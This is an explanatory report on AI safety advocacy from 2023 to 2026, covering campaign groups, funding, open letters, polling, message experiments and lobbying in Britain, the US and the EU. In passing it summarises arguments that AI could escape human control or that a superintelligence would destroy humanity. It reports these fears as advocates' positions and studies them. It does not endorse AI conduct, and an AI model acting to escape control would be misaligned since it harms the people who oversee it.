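# Campaigning on AI risk: the strategy, wins and setbacks of AI safety advocacy since 2023

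## The groups, what they want and how they are funded

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments and companies to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Few people outside the field noticed it until 2023. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who feared advanced AI had mostly done research or spoken to officials in private, partly because they thought publicity might set off a race to build it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Volunteer movements, lobbying groups, parents, unions and election committees have since joined in, and their aims differ.

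### Two kinds of worry

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass harm. The harm could come through misuse, as when someone uses a model to design a biological weapon, or through loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People with this worry watch frontier AI above all: the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Many of them fear superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. (The White House has used "Super Intelligence" for all AI since September 2026, which is a much broader thing.)

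Everyday harms are the damage AI does now to ordinary people. Chatbots hurt children, employers cut jobs, automated decisions discriminate, and data centers raise power bills.

For years the two camps competed for the same attention. Catastrophic risk drew much of its early support from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century, because extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. Researchers who studied biased algorithms saw this as a way of ignoring people already suffering. After FLI cited one of their papers in its 2023 letter, several of the researchers who wrote the paper publicly attacked the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring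 present harms was a privilege some people do not have. The catastrophic-risk camp answered that loss of control might do serious damage within a decade, so the contrast between present and future harms was false.

The groups differed even in their vocabulary. Schneier observed in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* that one camp spoke of safety, another of ethics, and others of security or economics.

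Shared opponents have since brought them closer. Both camps fought preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2026 FLI put together a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" whose endorsers included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the American Federation of Teachers. But the alliance has limits. Leicht argues in *the flood* that child-safety groups, unions and populists would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety.

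### What the groups ask for

The mildest demand is a transparency law, which requires AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a license for their models. Encode, a small team founded by Sneha Revanur, lists three such state laws among its wins: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Encode also worked for a federal law against deepfake pornography. Two other groups press for disclosure and for outside testing of frontier models: Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group led by former congressman Brad Carson, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit.

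Other groups want standards that the government sets and enforces. The Alliance for Secure AI, which the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser started in 2025, has asked Congress for minimum federal standards that states may exceed. FLI's declaration goes further, with mandatory testing of consumer AI products before release and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

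PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants a binding international treaty to pause the training of more capable AI models until developers meet stated safety conditions. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, writing for the group, call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". They say that the group chose it because a movement needs one clear demand, and that it would back a better instrument if one appeared. They think the cause lacks salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, more than it lacks good arguments. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

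Other groups want a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 FLI gathered signatures for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. ControlAI, a British group, lobbies legislators for a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to shut down the race to build superintelligence. Stop AI, a small San Francisco group that practices civil disobedience, wants the ban to be permanent.

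The demands for a pause and a ban are more alike than the words suggest. PauseAI also holds that nobody should build superintelligence before people know how to control it, and FLI's prohibition could be lifted. The pause is stricter in one respect, because it would also stop the next ordinary frontier model, which a ban on superintelligence alone would leave legal. That distinction depends on being able to define where superintelligence begins.

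Older civic groups also work on AI, and they came to it through everyday harms. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies on children's safety. Public Citizen is a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Teachers', actors' and writers' unions have campaigned on jobs, schools and the use of their members' work as training data. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) watch for surveillance and censorship, including in laws that other campaigners support.

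### Six factions, and where the map blurs

Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, describes six factions in American AI politics in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide she updated three days after the November 2026 midterm elections. The Tech Right, whose big donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation helps China and that one federal law should override state laws. AI Safety believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier companies need binding rules now. AI Ethics is concerned with bias and discrimination. AI Populists care less about the technology itself than about who controls it, and they want to make accepting AI-industry money a political liability. Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

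The last group is the MAGA Populists, conservatives from President Trump's base. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, they fear the power of a tiny elite and AI's effects on families, children and local communities. They favor measures such as limits on minors' access to chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley is their most prominent officeholder. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also places Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in this group.

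The map is a good first guide, but several of its factions are coalitions with internal disagreements. The September edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* sets MIRI's purists against donors and staff who see Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as the best hope. Unions are also divided. Building trades unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring, while two unions of teachers and professors help fund the Guardrails Alliance, an election committee that campaigns against AI-industry money. On child safety, Encode and the advocacy group Fairplay want companies to check users' ages, but EFF opposes this as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

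The factions also overlap. Gage classes the Guardrails Alliance as AI Populists, but its largest single donor as of September was an OpenAI employee. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), one of its advisers told AI safety readers that theirs is the same fight against corporate power that labor has always led. In Congress, the progressive caucus chair Greg Casar has been looking for common ground with right-wing libertarians on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Claiming to speak for a faction doesn't prove influence in it. Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but people close to the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any access to the White House.

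The map is also American, whereas PauseAI has a presence in more than 15 countries.

### Who pays

Most of the large donors made their money in technology. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025 and is expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, until recently called Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI. Many of these figures are estimates, and they overstate what campaigners have to spend because they also cover research. In 2025 the Center for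 AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, warned that it would close within 30 days because its traditional donors had turned it down.

Unlike the other campaigning groups, FLI has an endowment. The money came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show $670.5 million in contributions that year and net assets of $537.1 million at the end of it. A year later, net assets were $11.6 million. FLI had lost about $90 million on asset sales and, according to its 2022 accounts, given $372.7 million to other charities. The $665.8 million still cited as its endowment is therefore long out of date.

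FLI received $45.2 million in 2025, about 99% of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*. The foundation is a related body whose board includes FLI's executive director. It reported assets of $147.7 million in its 2022 filing, according to Siviq, a database of nonprofits. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million in 2024. The 2025 spending included $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million for marketing and communications, and $5.0 million for payroll. FLI says in *Finances* that it refuses money from governments, Big Tech and AI companies, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions.

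The street movements have much smaller budgets. According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI had spent under $600,000 in three years, about what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spends on marketing in six weeks. PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. FLI backs PauseAI US and announced a recommended grant of $200,000 in *PauseAI US* (2026). Encode's donors also include FLI, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it refuses donations from corporations and from executives of top AI companies.

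Some groups do accept money linked to AI companies. Employees of these companies give to several election committees, and Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million in 2026 to work on AI's risks. Opponents can easily use a donor's interest in an AI company to attack a group, though that interest doesn't make the group's argument wrong.

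### What each kind of group may do

US law gives advocates three main vehicles. The numbers in the first two names refer to sections of the tax code.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | A limited part of its work | May not support or oppose candidates | Gifts are tax-deductible; names can stay private |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | No limit, if it serves the group's purpose | May take part, but not as its main activity | Gifts are not deductible; names can usually stay private |
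| Super PAC | Not its purpose | May raise and spend unlimited sums, but may not coordinate with candidates | Must report its donors |

This is why organizations often come in pairs or clusters. FLI is a 501(c)(3), so it cannot endorse candidates. The Center for AI Safety is also a 501(c)(3), and its Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), lobbies more heavily. Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), works with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group's name, which can keep the original donors hidden. Both sides of the AI fight use 501(c)(4)s. Build American AI, an industry group, holds roughly $50 million and discloses no donors, as Gage noted in September. PauseAI has been a registered Dutch foundation since February 2024, so these US categories don't apply to it.

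### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: FLI publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI; the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws.
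- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- October 2025: FLI publishes its call for a ban on superintelligence.
- December 2025: President Trump orders a task force to sue states over their AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: FLI launches the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- June 2026: Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act, loses a congressional primary in New York.
- September 2026: The White House adopts "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI.
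- November 3, 2026: Rival AI super PACs face their first general election.
- November 2026: The Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sue leading AI companies to freeze new models.
- December 3, 2026: Post-election spending reports fall due at the Federal Election Commission.

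## Open letters, publicity and public opinion

The pause letter of March 2023 set a pattern that campaigners have followed since. An organization writes a short text and gathers signatures from people the press already quotes. Reporters cover the signatories and ask officials to respond. Ministers, and researchers who had worried in private, can then raise the subject without sounding odd. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* aims, according to its preface, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The phrase means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it.

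Famous signatories attract press coverage. When FLI released its statement calling for a ban on AI superintelligence on October 22, 2025, Bloomberg headlined its story *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), putting the prince before a scientist whose research helped create modern AI.

### Four texts compared

| Text | Demand | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
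| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk | No laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific action | Leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies | Heads of government discussed the risk; Britain held its summit |
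| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Scientists, clergy, royalty, retired officials and tens of thousands of others | The demand became part of the 2026 declaration |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, from off-switches to child protection | Unions, churches, parents' groups and AI safety groups | FLI held an assembly in Washington |

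The pause letter came out a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI's concerns in it ranged from AI-generated propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything, and Yudkowsky objected that a six-month pause was far too short. A year later, FLI observed that instead of pausing, companies had invested heavily in infrastructure to train even larger systems.

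Supporters credit the letter with making governments take AI more seriously. One signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, later chaired the British government's taskforce on advanced models. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the four months before the letter, and ministers would have had to respond to them anyway, so nobody can say how much of the new urgency came from the letter.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety asked for much less, in a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The head of an AI company could sign it without halting any work, and Altman did. *Big bang, low bar* reports that officials in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament were soon discussing existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. All this happened before the Bletchley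 summit. If the aim was to get officials talking, the statement was probably the most successful of the four texts, though it proposed no policy for them to adopt.

The 2025 statement again made a concrete demand, and it drew a wider range of signatories. They included a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates, according to Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for FLI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that no earlier open letter on AI safety had drawn a broader group.

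The signature totals vary with the date and the page. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported almost 65,000 in its October 2025 newsletter. A copy of the statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI's list of open letters gives 134,015. The 2023 extinction statement had far fewer names, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judged that it had captured the most public and media attention of any such effort.

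The fourth text began at a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that about 90 political, religious and community leaders came without knowing who else would be there. The agenda, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives the dates as January 26–28 and credits the institute with the preamble.

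*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists a ban on superintelligence as one of 33 principles. Others deal with monopolies, bailouts, personal data, and chatbots that foster emotional attachment in children. The word "extinction" does not appear. This allowed the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals to endorse the same text as PauseAI and ControlAI. But legislators cannot tell from it which principles the endorsers would fight for. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some liability provisions still needed work.

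### A book, a film and paid advertising

Other campaigners appealed directly to the public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical re-examination of the book, traces its argument to older work by I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom. The argument is that AI that can improve itself would set off an intelligence explosion, producing a superintelligence whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity.

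*The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, came out in 2026. In it, Roher, an expectant father, asks researchers and company heads what sort of world his child will live in.

Films have changed public debate before. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive killer whales. Bestseller lists and ticket sales can't show whether the AI book and film did the same, because they don't measure what the audience thought before and after.

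FLI also bought advertising, mainly to win support for regulation. Its Protect What's Human campaign began in February 2026, and *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) puts the cost at $8 million, more than FLI spent on all marketing and communications in 2025. Few figures on the campaign's reach are public. FLI's newsletter grew from more than 60,000 subscribers in October 2025 to more than 70,000 in 2026, but the advertising may have contributed little to that growth.

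### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities in the United States and Britain say they want rules for AI. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed the technology down. This is stronger evidence than a plain question about "regulation" would give, because respondents had to accept slower development. In Britain, 89% want an independent regulator with enforcement powers and 15% think there is enough regulation now, according to polling reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum.

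Organizations outside the AI safety movement also find public unease about AI. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, yet its *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* reports that far more people see AI as a threat to the economy than as an opportunity. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults for it in May and June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. A year later, 42% of the 2,055 UK adults Deltapoll surveyed for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* said they deliberately limited their AI use, largely because of privacy and security concerns.

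Poll answers depend heavily on the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 US workers, 32% expected fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. The polls used different samples, but they also differed in whether they asked about the country or the respondent.

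The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own polls show how much a pollster can influence results through wording. For *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between paired statements on February 19–20. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, society protects children and privacy, and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%.

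Each statement combines several positions, so a voter who wanted both child protection and fast development had no way to say so. The second statement also left out medical cures and competition with China, which opponents of regulation would surely have included. In another pair, FLI reported that 73% supported protecting children and families from AI designed to create dependency, while 15% chose the statement that AI should be allowed to act as a tutor, coach or companion. Those two views are compatible, since someone can like AI tutors and still want to protect children.

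The same poll found 69% in favor of prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it, with 9% against. In FLI's October 2025 poll, 64% said nobody should develop it before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The results are close, but both questions make safety a condition for going ahead, and few people will say they want an unsafe version. A question that described enforcement, such as inspections of data centers or a treaty with China, would be a harder test of public support.

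The October poll found that 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, overstated this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who gave another answer, or none, as an opponent of the race.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, found that support varies widely with the task and setting, so even a neutral question about "AI" hides these differences. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) therefore asked Britons about each use separately, including facial recognition in policing, cancer-risk assessment and driverless cars, and recorded the benefits and concerns people saw in each.

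### Support without salience

People can want rules on AI without caring enough to vote on them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. The use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

People can believe AI is dangerous without worrying about it much. In an older US survey that *Effective AI Outreach* cites, 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but an estimated 72% worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life.

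The internet search data that Trippenbach and colleagues examined show no sign that the letters set off a wave of public interest. Despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, few people ever searched for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025. They rose when the press reported that the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, was suing OpenAI. Searches are a crude measure, since people can worry about something without looking it up.

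It is unclear how public concern about AI has changed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, instead describe this concern as steady at around 60% across various polls. Different survey questions could explain the gap, but neither figure is evidence that the warnings made people much more afraid.

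### Testing the messages

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* joined those who said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 3,000 people split between the US and the UK that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

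In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, and a control group read nothing. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capabilities. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

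The existential headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The closest result to a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

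*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the finding as refuting the distraction charge. The finding is good evidence about the opinions of individual readers. But the critics were also talking about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, which are all limited and which an experiment with headlines cannot measure.

Campaigners also need to know which message makes people act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025, using 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least persuasive. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most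 groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds put it fourth of the six.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that ranking. First, people in focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Second, people are poor judges of what will influence them. In a climate campaign described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said they would respond to gentle, polite messages, but urgent instructions did better when researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people.

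In a British trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

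The trial's results agree with the American survey's on extinction but not on jobs. In the trial, jobs did much less well against environmental harms, a theme the American survey had not offered. Research of this kind is cheap. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message experiments in both countries, had a budget of $52,750, less than 1% of the reported cost of FLI's advertising campaign.

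### The dispute over leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should open with jobs and children, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself sounds like fiction. They also take more notice of dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

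*The Day After* is an awkward case for this theory because the film affected public opinion even though the catastrophe it showed had never happened. Proponents of the theory reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation is reasonable, but they developed it afterwards to fit the case.

Some people reject the extinction message because they think it is false. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum essay replied that they would join a movement about harms that are visible now, but not one devoted only to extinction. They thought a movement of that kind would help AI companies with their marketing.

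Open letters are mainly for officials, journalists and scientists, so a warning of extinction that doesn't move most voters can still persuade a minister to hold a summit. The essay acknowledges this and credits ControlAI with using warnings of catastrophe to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that such warnings do little to reduce concern about everyday problems.

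The other difficulty is that people mobilized by a narrow concern may not support broader goals. Someone who signs a petition because of a power bill may have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence. The essay argues that narrow campaigns can grow, and points to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. Her father's campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. The essay suggests that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight could serve both child safety and the control of frontier AI, but calls that overlap the least proven part of its argument.

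## Persuading officials and legislators directly

Few people write AI policy, so campaigners can try to reach them in person without first winning over the public. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people worldwide matter most, including ministers, their advisers, senior officials and leading journalists. It suggests that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

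### Fellows, briefings and drafting

Few legislators' offices employ anyone who understands how AI models work. In Washington, fellowships provide some of that expertise. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays specialists in AI and other technologies to work for a year or more in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Hosts get their help for free, and fellows learn how government works and may stay in government afterwards.

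Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was a major early funder of Horizon. Critics objected in 2023 that a donor worried about catastrophic risk was helping to pay the people who advised Congress on AI. Horizon replied that fellows answer to their host offices. A fellow's effect on any particular bill is hard to trace because the work goes out under the legislator's name.

Advocates outside government offer private briefings and help with drafting. Supplying draft text saves a busy office time and lets advocates propose the definitions. Agencies also need technical help. CeSIA, for example, works with the European Union's AI Office on tests for harmful manipulation by AI.

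People who depend on access to officials are tempted to tone down what they say. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil society groups, most of which had earlier signed a call for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA debated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own text.

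The drafters reasonably bet that caution would suit one audience, but the essay objects that officials who adopt a rule without knowing the reason for it cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

### Britain's summit, institute and missing law

The best-known case of successful private persuasion is that of Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from 2022 to 2024. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht credits Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates for the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute, which the government created to test frontier models.

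At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Companies made further safety commitments at a second summit in Seoul, and a panel of scientists began a regular international report on the risks.

Campaigners cannot claim all the credit, because company heads were giving Sunak similar warnings and he wanted Britain to lead in technology. Companies let the institute test their models by agreement, and no law obliged them to.

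The politics changed within 15 months. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Days later, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work to concentrate on crime and national security. But the institute kept its technical staff, which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put at over a hundred in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

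Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but no such law has followed. King Charles's speech to Parliament that July repeated the aim but proposed no specific law, as Coulter reported in *Britain’s new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*. The speech of May 2026 also contained no AI bill, according to Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026).

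Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and made Narayan the first British AI minister with a seat in the cabinet (Akin Gump, *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister*, 2026). Narayan said in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". That month, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

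In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. According to its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the government lacks, among other things, a statutory power to obtain access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop dangerous systems.

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

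Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. That access is valuable. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute, the early campaign's main achievement in Britain, has thus become an argument against the law campaigners want next. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

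The government's position isn't entirely consistent. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would still be weaker than a duty on every developer, because ministers could choose not to use it.

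### The Biden order

US President Joe Biden met AI researchers and critics of the industry in San Francisco in June 2023. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute that had received Open Philanthropy money for work on AI, advised officials on the AI executive order that Biden issued on October 30, 2023.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of safety tests. The requirement applied above 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model known at the time had needed. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which addressed the concerns of people worried about everyday harms. The Commerce Department then set up its own AI Safety Institute.

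Leading companies had already promised outside testing in voluntary commitments they made at the White House that July. The order turned part of that promise into a legal duty to report, but it did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it without one. The testing center survived, but the government has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still within the Commerce Department, as Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

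A statute would have been harder to undo, and the Senate tried to prepare for one. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held three closed briefings on AI for all senators and nine forums with outside experts during the 2023–24 Congress. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Congress then paid little attention to AI until 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous. By then, much of what senators had learned was obsolete.

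### The EU AI Act

The European Union passed a statute regulating AI. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for systems that sort job applicants or help the police. A general-purpose model has no single use, so most duties would have fallen on the businesses that built products with it. FLI and other AI safety groups asked legislators to put duties on the model's developer as well.

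ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation, and it probably did as much for that argument as any briefing. A year later France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation. The European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. Negotiators kept binding rules in the final deal of December 2023, in two tiers:

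- Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Digital rights groups, including Access Now and the network European Digital Rights, had lobbied on different parts of the bill. They won bans on indiscriminately scraping images to build facial recognition databases and on most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. But the groups failed to get a complete ban on live facial recognition by police, and the law exempts national security.

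The duties for the most capable models were too general to follow without more detail, so independent experts wrote a code of practice. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting. The Commission published the code in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the law by following the code or by some other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

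In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late, and companies and several governments wanted more time. The resulting delays mostly affected the rules on how businesses and authorities use AI.

| Obligation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as emotion recognition at work | Apply since February 2025 |
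| Duties on general-purpose models, both tiers | Apply since August 2025; models already on sale by then have until August 2027 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | Applies since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Apply since August 2026; older systems had until December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
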